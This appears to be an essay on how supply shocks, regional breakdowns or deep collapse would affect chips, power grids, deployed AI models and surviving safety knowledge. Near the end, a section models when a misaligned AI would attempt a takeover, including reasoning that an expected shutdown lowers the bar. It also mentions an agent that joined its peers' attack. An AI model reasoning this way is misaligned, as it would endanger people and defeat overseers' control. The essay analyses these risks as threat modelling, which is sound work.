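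AI would also take longer to rebuild than industry. The first industrial societies took more than two centuries to produce large language models. People with good records could move faster, but even the shortest estimates for a return to steam and steel don't include the additional time needed before anyone could train a frontier model.

### How far the past applies

When Rome lost Britain, people elsewhere kept their cities, ships and books. Davies (2024) points out in *From Regions to the World* that severe crises in the past stayed within regions, but today's can be global. A worldwide collapse would leave no untouched neighbour to trade with or copy from. History therefore has many examples of regional breakdown but none of the deep collapse described here.

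The closest precedent for a collapse of connected societies is the Late Bronze Age, when trade and diplomacy linked Egypt, Mycenaean Greece, Assyria and Babylonia. This network began to collapse around 1200 BCE and fell in less than a century. Kemp considers it a better guide to the modern world than isolated societies such as Rapa Nui, and calls the modern world "simply an intensification of the past". Riggins replies in Peace Magazine that Kemp contradicts this elsewhere and that past collapses may not be a guide to the future at all.

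Modern societies differ greatly from past ones in some ways. An ice-age hunter-gatherer in Europe used about 4,000 calories of energy a day, counting fuel as well as food, while the average European now uses around 230,000. More than half of the world's people live in cities, which collapse has usually hit hardest. Industrial farming supports far more people than could feed themselves without it, so losing power and trade could kill far more people than Rome's fall did.

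Other differences would help survivors, who would have germ theory, scrap metal and millions of libraries. Modern connections would spread the first shock, but once transport and communications failed, survivors would again be in separate groups, as Rodriguez's argument against extinction requires. One can consistently expect a modern collapse to be much deadlier than past ones and still expect humanity to recover.

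Kemp puts the chance of a global societal collapse before 2100 at between 20% and 50%, according to Peace Magazine. Spread evenly over the remaining years, that is about 0.3% to 0.9% a year, within the 0.2% to 1% range used earlier to compare collapse with AI forecasts. At those rates, the chance of collapse is 3% to 8% before Cotra's date for self-sufficient AI and 14% to 37% before Lee's. These figures depend on Kemp's judgement about nuclear weapons, climate change and other modern dangers, because there is no historical record of how often global industrial societies fail.

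## How chip and power supplies can fail, and how they have held up

No global industrial society has ever collapsed, but parts of one fail quite often. In 2026, war in the Gulf cut off about a third of the world's helium, which chip factories need, and disabled several data centres, yet chip sales reached a record a few months later. In 2025, Spain and Portugal lost nearly all their electricity within seconds, but Spain had its power back by the next morning. Anyone who expects a collapse to end AI progress needs to explain why the next failure would be harder to absorb.

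### From quartz to data centre

An AI chip starts as a design, usually from a company that owns no factory. *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability*, a report by Martin, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) for the research organisation RAND, puts the American and European share of the intellectual property behind high-end processors at 94%. Refiners turn mined silicon dioxide into pure silicon, and other companies grow it into ingots and slice the ingots into wafers. A factory called a fab then builds circuits on each wafer in many layers. The wafers are cut into chips, which are tested, packaged and assembled into servers. The servers go into a data centre with enough electricity and cooling to run them.

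One to three companies do nearly all the work at four of these steps, while dozens compete at some of the others. The last column of the table is an inference from how each step works.

| Step | Main suppliers | What would stop first without them |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography, which prints the circuit patterns | ASML (Netherlands), the only maker of the most advanced machines | New fabs; existing machines would run until they needed parts |
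| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC, mostly in Taiwan | New processors, within months |
| High-bandwidth memory, stacked beside the processor | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Finished AI chips, even with processors to spare |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory | TSMC, mostly in Taiwan | Finished AI chips, including many with processors made elsewhere |

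Taiwan's share of chipmaking depends on which chips one counts. In the 2021 data that Martin and colleagues use, Taiwan made 41% of logic chips (the kind that do a device's calculating) with features smaller than 22 nanometres, slightly less than the United States and Europe together. TSMC alone made 92% of those with features smaller than ten nanometres, which are the ones AI depends on. TSMC's share of the world's contract chipmaking revenue has also grown, from 54% in 2021 to around 70% in 2025.

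Building chip factories in other countries protects the chip supply less than it seems to if a later production step stays in the original country. In 2025, TSMC began making Nvidia's newest AI processors in Arizona, but they still had to be sent to Taiwan for advanced packaging.

### Many weak links and few stoppages

A list like this makes the industry look as if it should break down constantly. Some made-up numbers show why it might seem so. Suppose that a chip factory needs fifty inputs, each from a single source, and that each source has a 1% chance of an interruption in any year. If the interruptions are independent, the chance of at least one is

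1 − 0.99^50,

or about 39%. A factory like this would lose a supplier every two or three years.

But losing a supplier rarely stops production. The factory may have stocks, another seller may have spare supply, or engineers may find a way to use less. If these measures keep nine interruptions in ten from halting production, the chance of a serious stoppage falls to about 5% a year.

The calculation changes if some of the sources share a cause of failure. Suppose that ten of the fifty are on the same island, and that a single event with a 1% yearly chance would stop all ten. Each source is as reliable as before, and the chance of at least one interruption falls a little, to about 34%, because the ten failures now happen together instead of in separate years. But the chance of losing ten or more at once rises from about 1 in 14 billion to slightly over 1 in 100. Such an industry would look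 very dependable for decades, and its managers would have little experience of simultaneous losses large enough to ruin them.

Unrelated failures can also add up if the first has already used up the stocks. In early 2021 car makers were short of chips, mostly cheap, old-fashioned ones, because demand had recovered from the pandemic faster than they expected. A winter storm then shut Samsung's fab in Texas, and a fire damaged a Renesas plant in Japan that made chips for cars. Martin and colleagues blame the shortage on the fire alone, which can't be right, since car factories had been cutting output since January. They also cite a forecast that the shortage would cost the car industry $210 billion in revenue that year.

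### RAND's exercise on Taiwan

The largest group of AI suppliers that could all fail from the same cause is in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. RAND ran a tabletop exercise, a structured game played through discussion, to find out how Americans might respond to losing access to Taiwanese chips. The players came from the US executive branch, Congress and industries that use chips. The organisers put each group in a separate room, gave it a decision to make and some suggested responses, then brought the groups together to explain their choices. RAND staff decided whether the choices would have worked and scripted everything that China, Taiwan and the rest of the world did.

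Both versions of the game began with a Chinese "quarantine" of Taiwan in an imagined 2025. Chinese forces inspected ships and aircraft, and China banned Taiwan from selling high-end chips to the United States.

In the peaceful version, Taiwan agreed to unification after a year of debate. The fabs kept running under Chinese control, although many skilled workers left and Western companies became less willing to share designs. Industry players mostly wanted to keep buying from the fabs. Government players saw a grave security threat and wanted to act immediately, but all their proposals would have taken several years to reduce the country's dependence.

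In the contested version, Taiwan refused unification and stopped all exports of high-end chips. China then restricted the island's fuel, and chip output fell to zero. In this version the groups agreed, and even the industry players wanted the government to decide who should get the remaining chips. RAND had ruled out military action, so the United States could either give up on Taiwan's autonomy or accept years of lower economic output, possibly a depression.

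The players had not realised how dependent they were, or how long new fabs would take. Some proposed stockpiling or recycling chips, but Martin and colleagues thought this was unlikely to work. Manufacturers design each leading-edge processor for one product, so a company that runs out of phone chips can't use another company's. A production line set up for one processor also can't easily switch to another.

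RAND says the exercise did not produce definitive results. It was a single game, nobody played China as an opponent who could adapt, and the amount of lost production was set in the script. It is better evidence of how badly prepared officials were in 2022 than of what would happen in a real crisis. The two versions would affect AI very differently. After peaceful unification, chips would still be supplied but under different control, so AI development could continue, perhaps with more rivalry. The contested version is close to the supply shock defined at the start, since the United States would still have its government and its power stations.

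### How long replacement would take

Martin and colleagues estimate that the United States and its allies would need two to five years to build enough capacity to make up for Taiwan's. They call their assumptions about equipment, permits and workers optimistic.

TSMC's first fab in Arizona supports the upper end of that range. It began volume production in late 2024, about four and a half years after the company announced it in May 2020. TSMC could send its own engineers, use its usual suppliers and draw on a generous American subsidy. The site still produces only a small fraction of what Taiwan does. After a war or a blockade, the engineers might be unable to leave Taiwan. Governments would probably issue permits much faster, but that would not shorten the time needed to train people to run a fab.

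SEMI (2026), the chip industry's trade association, reports that worldwide billings for chipmaking equipment were 45% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before. Some of that equipment will go to fabs outside Taiwan and make a later loss easier to bear. But the boom also means that equipment makers have less spare capacity for an emergency, and that AI companies would have more to replace than when RAND made its estimate. Five years therefore seems a more sensible planning figure than two for a complete loss of Taiwan's output, though partial relief would come sooner.

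### The helium shock of 2026

The RAND exercise was hypothetical, but chipmakers did lose a major source of helium in 2026. Fabs use helium to carry heat away from wafers and lithography machines and to find tiny leaks in vacuum chambers, and it has no good substitute. Most of it is a by-product of natural gas processing. According to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*, Qatar produced about 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic metres in 2025.

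Accounts differ on when the attacks on Qatar's gas plants began. Tom's Hardware gives 28 February, the day the war with Iran started, but reports made at the time date them to 2 March. Qatar's defence ministry announced that day that Iranian drones had targeted an energy facility, and the state company QatarEnergy stopped producing liquefied natural gas and associated products shortly afterwards, according to S&P Global's *QatarEnergy suspends LNG production after military attacks* (2026). On 4 March the company declared force majeure, which releases a seller from contracts it cannot fulfil, according to MEED's *QatarEnergy issues force majeure to customers*. Missile strikes later that month damaged two of its fourteen gas production lines, and the company first estimated that repairs would take three to five years, according to S&P Global's *QatarEnergy expects 3-5 years to repair LNG facilities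 after strikes* (2026). Meanwhile, Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz stopped most shipments.

The alarming forecasts had sensible reasons. Liquid helium slowly warms and escapes, so suppliers usually have to deliver it within 45 days. One consultant thought chipmakers could store about six weeks' supply. About 200 special containers were stuck near the strait, and South Korea had bought almost 65% of its imported helium from Qatar. Tom's Hardware concluded that the shortage was weeks away from affecting fabs.

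Other analysts expected much less trouble. Oxford Economics' *Chip sector has enough helium, for now* (2026) argued in April that chipmakers could easily outbid other buyers and that recycling and reserves would protect the biggest companies. It also warned that a single missing input could still halt a whole production line. Ten weeks into the shortage, industry analyst Dan Hutcheson's *The Iran War's Helium disconnect Update* found no measurable effect on chip sales or production. The chipmaker GlobalFoundries expected the disruption to lower its quarterly profit margins by about half a percentage point.

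Hutcheson had predicted this in March. Much of his evidence came from companies with strong reasons to reassure their investors, but later evidence supports him. *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter* (Chen, 2026) reports third-quarter sales of $517.7 billion, up 24.1% on the previous quarter. Higher prices can raise sales even if output does not grow, so this figure is not conclusive on its own. Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) quotes a chemist who, by early November, had not heard of any company closing a plant, although about 30% of the world's helium supply was still cut off. One American chipmaker said that one of its three suppliers was rationing helium.

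Recycling explains much of this. TSMC recovers 80 to 90% of the helium it uses, according to Hutcheson. A fab that uses 100 units a week and recovers 85 has to buy only 15, so losing a third of its purchases would leave it five units short. Without recycling, it would be 33 units short. The forecast based on six weeks of stock also effectively assumed that no more helium would arrive. If the stock only had to replace a missing third, it would last eighteen weeks, provided the company could keep the helium from escaping.

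The other reason is that chipmakers could pay more than most other users of helium. An analyst at Bloomberg Economics pointed out that they also had reason to protect AI chips, which earn more than consumer ones. So in an ordinary shortage, AI may be among the last things to suffer. In a regional breakdown, though, a government might send scarce supplies to hospitals and power stations whatever an AI company offered to pay.

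Chipmakers got through the year partly by switching to other helium suppliers. In 2025, Taiwan bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases from Qatar, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). By July 2026, the United States was the leading source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang, 2026) describes that shift as a new danger. Russia had restricted helium exports in April, and China announced a temporary export ban in July. The United States no longer has its national reserve, because it finished selling the system to a private company in 2024 (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*). An interruption in American supply would therefore do much more harm than the first interruption did.

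The end of the helium shortage depends more on shipping through the strait than on repairs. QatarEnergy's chief executive announced on 5 December that the damaged lines should restart between mid and late 2029 (Varghese, 2026, *First North Field East LNG train due in first half of '27*). But in March the company expected the damage to reduce its helium exports by only 14%, less than 5% of world supply. Reuters' *QatarEnergy Ready to Restart LNG Output, Reach Current Capacity in One Month* (2026) quotes a source who thought in June that the undamaged plants could return to full output within a month. Most of the missing helium could therefore come back fairly soon after the strait reopened to normal traffic.

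The helium shock shows that the chip industry can lose a third of the supply of an essential material for at least eight months and keep growing. It is much weaker evidence about how the industry would cope with losing Taiwan, because helium from Wyoming can replace helium from Qatar, but no other company has a spare factory that makes the same processors as TSMC.

### Strikes on data centres

The same war showed that an attack can be a shared cause of failure, disabling several data centres at once. Cloud companies divide each of their regions into zones with separate buildings and power supplies, so that a fire or flood in one leaves the others running. In March 2026, strikes hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Amazon lost two of the three zones in one region, and restoring full service took months.

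Zones protect customers well only while their failures are independent, as with three stored copies of the same data. These zones were far enough apart that an accident at one would not disable the others, but all of them were within range of attack in the same war.

Customers with copies of their data on another continent could start again there if they could find enough free machines. A developer could protect a model's weights this way fairly cheaply, since a frontier model fits on a modest number of drives. The machines that train it are harder to replace, because nobody keeps a second giant campus idle in case the first is destroyed. Months of repairs at such a site would delay that company's next model but might not affect its rivals.

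### Restarting a dead grid

Most power stations need electricity to start, because their pumps, fans and controls run on it. After a complete blackout, operators begin with the few that can start without outside power, often hydroelectric stations with a battery or a diesel generator. Engineers call this a black start. Operators then use power from one of these stations to start a larger one, and reconnect homes and factories a block at a time.

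Supply has to match demand from second to second throughout a restart. If operators connect too many customers at once, the grid's frequency drops, other power stations disconnect to prevent damage, and the area may go dark again. Operators also have to synchronize separate live areas before joining them. They have to work quickly, because the batteries that keep substations and telephone masts working last only hours.

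On 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal failed shortly after half past twelve. Investigators traced the collapse to rising voltage. Power stations disconnected to prevent damage, which pushed the voltage higher and caused more to disconnect. Operators restarted hydroelectric stations and imported power from France and Morocco. Power was back in Portugal around midnight and in Spain early the next morning. Several people died, some from the fumes of emergency generators.

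The blackout is reassuring about restarts but otherwise rather worrying. A failure that hardly anyone had planned for spread across two countries in seconds. The operators who restored power had intact equipment, staff at work and two neighbours that could still supply electricity. After a regional breakdown, a grid might have none of these advantages. Its operators could still attempt a black start from their own dams, but with exhausted staff and failing telephones, and perhaps without knowing which lines were still standing.

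Chip factories take longer to recover from a power cut than the grid does. The interruption ruins the wafers inside the machines, and engineers have to clean and recalibrate equipment before production can resume. Samsung's Texas factory needed more than a month to return to normal after the 2021 storm, although the blackouts lasted only days.

Broken transformers can keep the power off for much longer. These machines raise the voltage for long-distance lines and lower it near the customer. The largest weigh hundreds of tonnes, and manufacturers usually build each one for a particular site. In the mid-2020s, buyers often waited two to four years for one, compared with about a year before the pandemic. Demand from new data centres built for the AI boom has helped lengthen the wait.

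An example shows why delivery times matter. Suppose a grid has 500 large transformers and 1% fail each year, so it needs five replacements a year. If each takes a year to arrive, about five are on order at any time, and a small store of spares is enough. If each takes three years, about fifteen are on order. A disaster that destroyed fifty at once would equal ten years of ordinary failures, and neighbouring grids might need replacements at the same time.

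Operators could restore power to some users before the three years were up by moving transformers from less important sites, rerouting power and rationing what they had. Hospitals and water pumps would come first. It would be hard to justify giving scarce power to a large AI data centre unless the government thought the AI was helping with the repairs or the war.

### Which of the reference cases are plausible

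A supply shock is easily the most plausible of the three. War or a long blockade around Taiwan could cause one without any other disaster, and replacing the lost output would probably take around five years. The helium shortage did not count as a supply shock because it never made chips scarce. A crisis over Taiwan would be harder to absorb because it would disrupt both fabrication and packaging, leaving buyers with few alternatives.

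A regional breakdown is possible, but chip and power failures would be unlikely to cause one unless government also failed for years. In Qatar, engineers repaired one of the damaged fuel plants within about nine months, during a continuing crisis, because the state and its main company still worked. A country that lost many transformers and also lost the ability to buy, guard and allocate new ones could remain without reliable power for most of a decade. The most likely cause of a regional breakdown is a large war. Fighting over Taiwan could cause a supply shock in most of the world and a regional breakdown in East Asia, where much of the AI hardware comes from.

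None of these events came close to a deep collapse. Each time, repair depended on people and equipment outside the damaged area, such as French power stations and American gas fields. A deep collapse would have to disable those as well, on several continents and for long enough that the people who knew how to rebuild the equipment had died or moved on to other work. Nuclear war or a severe engineered pandemic might do that, but a chip shortage of any length would not.

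## What deployed AI systems would do without suppliers and operators

Existing AI chips could keep running during a shortage of new ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that by the end of 2025 the main chip designers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s. That estimate excludes the chips in gaming computers, cars and robots, some of which can run small models. What this hardware did after a collapse would depend on who had the models, where there was still electricity and whether anyone could repair the machines.

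The table gives the likely outcome for three kinds of system. The entries are inferences from how the systems work, since none has been through a collapse.

| | Supply shock | Regional breakdown | Deep collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models reached over the internet | Keep running, with rationing; the company stays in control | Stop in the affected region; may continue elsewhere under the company or a government | Stop within days |
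| Open-weight models on local machines | Keep running; owners control them and developers still publish new versions | Keep running wherever the owner has power; some developers disappear | A few keep running on local power until the machines break |
| AI in vehicles, industry and weapons | Keeps running, though replacement parts become scarce | Systems that need a remote link stop; others obey whoever holds them | Most stop for lack of fuel, batteries or parts |

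### How long the chips would last

Most AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs). David Bader, a professor of data science, estimates that about 9% of GPUs fail each year, compared with about 5% of ordinary processors (reported in Mammadli, *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?*).

Meta's records from training one of its Llama models give almost the same figure. The run used about 16,000 GPUs for 54 days. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood lists 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from GPU memory. If each of those 220 interruptions had destroyed a GPU, the yearly loss would be

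(220 / 16,000) × (365 / 54),

or about 9%. But many interruptions do no lasting damage. *Leto* (2026) reports that restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, and that a separate study of 256 GPUs put the share at 73%. As a rate of permanent loss, 9% is therefore probably too high.

Weaker evidence suggests a much lower failure rate. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke traces the popular claim that GPUs last three years at most to a pseudonymous tweet quoting an unnamed Google architect. He counters it with Google's statement that some of its eight-year-old AI chips are still in full use, and with a comment on the forum Hacker News from someone whose university cluster had lost less than 20% of its GPUs in six years.

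If a fraction f of the chips fails each year and nobody replaces them, the share left after t years is (1 − f)^t. Half are left after

t = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − f)

years. At 9% a year, that is about 7 years. A loss of 20% over six years works out at about 3.7% a year, and half the chips would then remain after about 19 years.

| Years without replacements | Chips left at 9% a year | Chips left at 20% per six years |
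|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62% | 83% |
| 10 | 39% | 69% |
| 20 | 15% | 48% |

The failure rate of real chips changes over time. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) studied 19,319 GPUs from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. About 22% of them failed, many at around three and a half years. Both main kinds of failure were typical of bad resistors on the circuit boards, so a cheap part could disable an expensive GPU. Titan had places for about 19,000 GPUs but used more than 30,000 over its life, so staff installed over 10,000 replacements. A data centre full of chips of the same age and design might lose few of them for three years after a collapse and then many at once.

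Cooling greatly affected how long GPUs lasted. Titan's cold air came in from below, and more than 95% of GPUs in the bottom section of the cabinets survived three years, according to Goedecke. Within that section, over 90% of GPUs in the lowest positions survived six years, compared with a little over 60% in the highest. *SSH-Net* (2026) also found that GPUs at the top of Titan's cabinets failed sooner. Human survivors with poor air conditioning would do well to switch off the hottest machines first.

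Other parts of an AI server can fail before its GPUs do. In *DumpsterCluster* (2026), Cao, Guo and colleagues report running a cluster of 128 second-hand GPUs for a year. They recorded 58 incidents and fixed 50 of them with resets. The other eight required replacing five CPUs, two network cards and one GPU. The team had tested the GPUs beforehand, discarded the weak ones and kept 10% extra, so unscreened old hardware without spares would do worse. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites much higher figures from IBM, where hardware failed at a rate of 2 to 5% a month and many cases needed repair by the vendor. Without repairs, half of such a system would be out of action in one to three years.

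Old chips also need a lot of power. Cao and colleagues estimate that their cluster, running a model with 70 billion parameters, could cause over 40 times the carbon emissions of current hardware for the same amount of text, mainly because it uses much more electricity. Mihir Kshirsagar writes in Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* that used data-centre chips also need cooling, networking and expertise, which few buyers have.

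Lighter use should make chips last longer, and Shilov reports in Tom's Hardware that the Google architect behind the three-year claim recommended it. A town with twenty working GPUs might run five and store the rest somewhere dry, though stored electronics age too. All these estimates assume that no chip needs a licence renewed by a company or government that no longer exists.

### Models reached over the internet

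A person who uses a frontier model through an app doesn't have a copy of the model. The phone sends a request to a data centre, where the company's machines run the model and send back a reply. This requires a working network, power, hardware and staff, and the user loses access if any of them fails.

A supply shock would leave all four in place. Suppose a company has 100 chips and uses 50 to serve customers and 50 for training and research. If it loses 9% of its chips each year, it has 62 left after five years. If it then stopped training and research and used every chip for customers, it could serve about a quarter more customers than before. Most companies would surely keep some research going and raise prices instead. Customers might mainly notice that the models had stopped improving.

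In a regional breakdown, a company could continue from another continent, as some cloud customers did after the strikes on Gulf data centres in 2026, if it had copies of its weights there and enough staff in the right place. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) reports that GPU errors on the Delta supercomputer wasted 320 hours of GPU time, and that the 5% of errors that took longest to clear caused 91% of the loss. Engineers there recover a faulty GPU by resetting the whole machine that contains it. A data centre with power but no engineers would gradually lose capacity to faults that a restart could fix.

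A government or armed group might also take over a data centre. It would have the weights and the chips, but perhaps none of the people who understood the model's known faults. In a deep collapse, there would be little to take over. Backup generators usually have fuel for a few days at most, and after that the weights would still be on the drives, but the model could not run without another source of power.

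### Models on private machines

Anyone who wants to run an open-weight model needs enough memory to hold it. The model's parameters are the same internal numbers as its weights, and developers can store each one with more or fewer bits. Since there are eight bits in a byte,

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8.

At four bits per parameter, which slightly reduces accuracy, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 GB and one with 27 billion takes up about 13.5 GB. Actual files are often somewhat bigger. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.8 at 28.8 GiB (about 31 GB) in 8-bit form, compared with the 27 GB calculated from its parameter count. Models also need working memory while they run. The smaller model can still run on a good laptop, but the larger one needs something like a server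 with eight H100s, which have 640 GB of memory in total.

The best open-weight models need even more hardware. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, first in late 2026, followed by Tencent's Hy4, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at four bits per parameter it would fill 18 H100s. Hy4 has 774 billion and would fit on five. The leading models for laptops are Qwen4 35B A3B and Inkling 2 Mini, with 35 and 26 billion parameters, according to Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)*.

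A model that fills a whole server stops when one of the server's chips does. If 9% of chips fail each year, the chance that all eight in a server still work after five years is

0.91^(8 × 5),

or about 2%. In a hall of 100 such servers, about two would still be complete. But 62% of the chips would still work, so a technician who moved the good ones together could fill about 62 servers. One person with a screwdriver and the right training would be worth about sixty servers, at least until the power supplies and network cards ran out.

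Laptops would be easier to keep running because there are so many of them and each works alone, and gaming hardware could also help. Fortune (2025) describes a proposal by Yardeni Research to link unused chips in homes, offices and universities into shared networks, which could be slower than a data centre but more resilient. That would work in a supply shock, but after a regional breakdown the connections between the machines might fail even if the machines still worked.

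Many of these models come from China. In July 2026, the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, were all open-weight models from Chinese companies, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). If society broke down in East Asia, those companies would stop releasing new versions and corrections, but copies already downloaded elsewhere would still work.

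### Which safety measures would survive

Some safety measures are part of the model, while others are things that its operator does.

| Safety measure | Where it is | What happens if the operator disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests | In the weights | It remains in every copy, unless someone changes the weights |
| Filters on requests and replies | On the operator's servers | They stop, unless the new user adds some |
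| Monitoring for misuse or strange behaviour | With the operator's staff and software | Nobody is watching |
| Account bans | In the operator's records | There are no accounts to ban |
| Updates | With the developer | Known faults stay, and nobody fixes new ones |

Open-weight models on private machines have never had most of the protections in the lower rows, so a collapse would make little difference to their safety. A frontier model would lose those protections along with its operator, but it would normally stop running too. The danger is greatest when a powerful model keeps running without its operator, for example in a data centre that an army has seized. Its trained behaviour would then be the only safeguard left, and anyone with the weights, some skill and enough hardware can change that behaviour through further training.

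In the newsletter Understanding AI, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that a model on a company's own machines cannot send anything back to its creators. This is good for privacy, but the developer cannot notice misuse. Many companies also worry that the replies of Chinese models may be compromised. Lambert thinks the models are probably safe, but with current techniques nobody can rule out a compromise without the training data. After a collapse, the only people who had that data might be impossible to reach.

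Trained behaviour can also become outdated even if nobody changes the model. A chatbot that tells a user with chest pain to call an ambulance gives sensible advice in 2026, but the same advice is useless where there are no ambulances.

### Models kept for emergencies

Some people already keep offline models for this sort of situation. In *How to run an LLM on your laptop* (2025), Willison, a software developer, links to an MIT Technology Review article about his plan for the end of the world, a USB stick holding a few open-weight models. He compares it to having "a weird, condensed, faulty version of Wikipedia". All the text of the English Wikipedia would also fit on the stick, since it takes 13.82 GB, almost exactly as much as a 27-billion-parameter model at four bits.

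Tulane University's *AI for the End of the Internet* recommends packing an offline model in an emergency bag. Its author is a former paramedic from Buras, a Louisiana town that Hurricane Katrina nearly destroyed. Project NOMAD is free software that puts Wikipedia, medical references, maps and school courses on a single computer, with an optional local model.

Small models are weakest at recalling facts, which is what people would most need from them. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (April 2026) found that two models small enough to run on a MacBook matched versions of GPT-5 on a general index. But on a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers, they scored −42 and −45, against −10 for GPT-5.

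Tests of first-aid advice have used even smaller models that run on a phone. In *HandsOnAid*, Salvi, Muna and Mushfique (2026) asked versions of a two-billion-parameter model 41 questions about emergencies. Four frontier models marked the answers from 0 to 5, and a medical professional gave similar scores to a sample. An answer that only told the user to call emergency services could not score above 2.

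The model averaged 1.26 before any special training. Training it on 4,441 first-aid questions with answers raised its average to 2.34, and letting it look up a similar example raised it to 2.51. Even then, 13.4% of the marks were 0 or 1, which meant the answer was wrong or unsafe, and no answer got full marks. The researchers also had the model check its own answers for danger, as a substitute for an operator's filter, but this barely changed the average score.

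Kang, Lee and colleagues got much better results in *Pocket RAG* (2026). On 200 multiple-choice questions based on a World Health Organization manual, three tiny models scored between 31% and 80.5% on their own, compared with 25% for guessing. When the best of them could search the manual, its score rose to 94.5%. But the questions came from that same manual, and choosing from four answers is far easier than telling a frightened person what to do.

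A 27-billion-parameter model would very probably give better advice than any of these. But the tests suggest that a small model is most useful for finding the right page in a reliable manual. Throwing away the manual to make room for the model would therefore be a mistake, and a printed copy also works without a battery.

### Vehicles, factories and weapons

AI built into a machine usually does one job. A camera system that rejects bruised apples on a packing line can run on a small computer beside the conveyor belt, without an internet connection. In a supply shock, it would work until a part failed. After a regional breakdown, it might still work but have no apples to sort.

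Vehicles depend more on people elsewhere. A driverless taxi service needs current maps, a mobile network and remote staff who help cars out of situations their software cannot handle. If the network failed, the company would have to take its cars off the road, even if their chips still worked. A self-steering tractor could keep working for longer, but it relies on signals from satellites that operators on the ground have to keep correcting.

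Weapons are the most worrying case because armies want them to work when an enemy has cut their communications, so some can do more without a remote operator than a driverless taxi can. Many of the restraints on their use are also outside the machine, in orders, legal advice and a chain of command. If a government fell, a local commander might still have working drones but nobody above him to forbid an attack. The AI would be as aligned with its user as before, but that user would be someone different or would no longer answer to anyone.

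Shortages would limit this danger over time. Drones need batteries, spare parts and usually explosives, and most stocks would run down within years. In a deep collapse, a warlord would probably find rifles easier to maintain than drones.

### Whether a misaligned AI would protect human industry

A misaligned AI that still needed people to run its power stations would seem to have good reason to keep those people alive, and might even try to prevent a collapse. Ajeya Cotra's point that AI systems would destroy themselves by killing everyone too early supports part of this, but only for systems that plan ahead and aim to keep running.

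Some harmful systems might do neither. The agent that joined its peers' attack in the METR investigation does not seem to have been planning for its long-term survival. If a system's only goal is a high score on its current task, that goal does not depend on having electricity next year.

Even a system that does plan ahead might accept a large risk. The following model is an illustration. Let s be the chance that an attempt to take power succeeds, r the chance that the system could then keep itself running without most people, and w the chance that it gets what it wants by waiting. It has reason to act now only if

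s × r > w.

With s at 50% and w at 40%, r has to be above 80%, so dependence on people is a strong restraint. But developers replace their models often, and a system that expected to be shut down next month might put w at only 5%. Then r only has to be above 10%, so even an almost 90% chance of destroying itself would not stop the system.

Rival AI systems could also damage industry that they all needed. Each would benefit from having power stations that work but might still attack a rival's, as human states have often done. A failed takeover, which William MacAskill lists as a possible cause of a setback, could also wreck infrastructure.

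AI systems' dependence on human workers would not protect everyone. Timothy B. Lee's estimate is tens of millions of workers, and even fifty million would be only about 0.6% of the world's population. A system that protected miners, electricians and chip engineers would not need to protect pensioners, or to let those workers choose their own government.

AI systems would stop depending on suppliers and operators in stages. An AI needs electricity every second and repairs every week or so, but it might not need new chips for a long time. If it could manage with 1% of today's stock and lost 9% of its chips a year, the stock would last about 49 years. The chips might well fail faster towards the end, but a system with plenty of hardware could survive losing the chip factories decades before it could replace them. It would still need people to maintain the grid until robots could do their work.

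A misaligned AI that depended on human suppliers and operators would have more reason to help automate their work than to preserve their jobs. Cotra forecasts that this dependence will more likely than not end completely by early 2036, while Lee's median is about forty years later. A deep collapse before the dependence ends would stop a misaligned AI, but after that the AI could survive a collapse even if people did not.

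## Whether knowledge of AI safety would survive as well as knowledge of AI

Once the last working chips had failed, survivors would know only what people had written down or could remember about AI. William MacAskill expects a severe setback to destroy most knowledge of alignment, but a commenter on his post about Sisyphus risk argued that he should compare how much people would forget about making AI safe with how much they would forget about making it capable. Survivors who had forgotten only alignment could go straight back to building powerful systems with little idea how to control them, whereas those who had forgotten both would first have to relearn how to build them.

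### Unequal losses

Some invented numbers show how much the difference matters. Suppose that a society with no knowledge of AI would need 40 years of research to build dangerously capable systems and 50 years to learn to align them. The 50 matches Stephen McAleese's guess for alignment, and neither figure includes the time needed to rebuild industry. If a share c of the capability work and a share s of the safety work survive, people still have to do

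(1 − c) × 40 years of capability research and (1 − s) × 50 years of safety research.

| Capability work that survives | Safety work that survives | Years to dangerous AI | Years to alignment | Alignment arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 40 | 50 | 10 years late |
| 50% | 50% | 20 | 25 | 5 years late |
| 80% | 20% | 8 | 40 | 32 years late |
| 20% | 80% | 32 | 10 | 22 years early |

If survivors saved equal shares of safety and capability research, alignment would still come after advanced AI, though with a shorter delay. For alignment to come first, they would have to save a larger share of the safety research.

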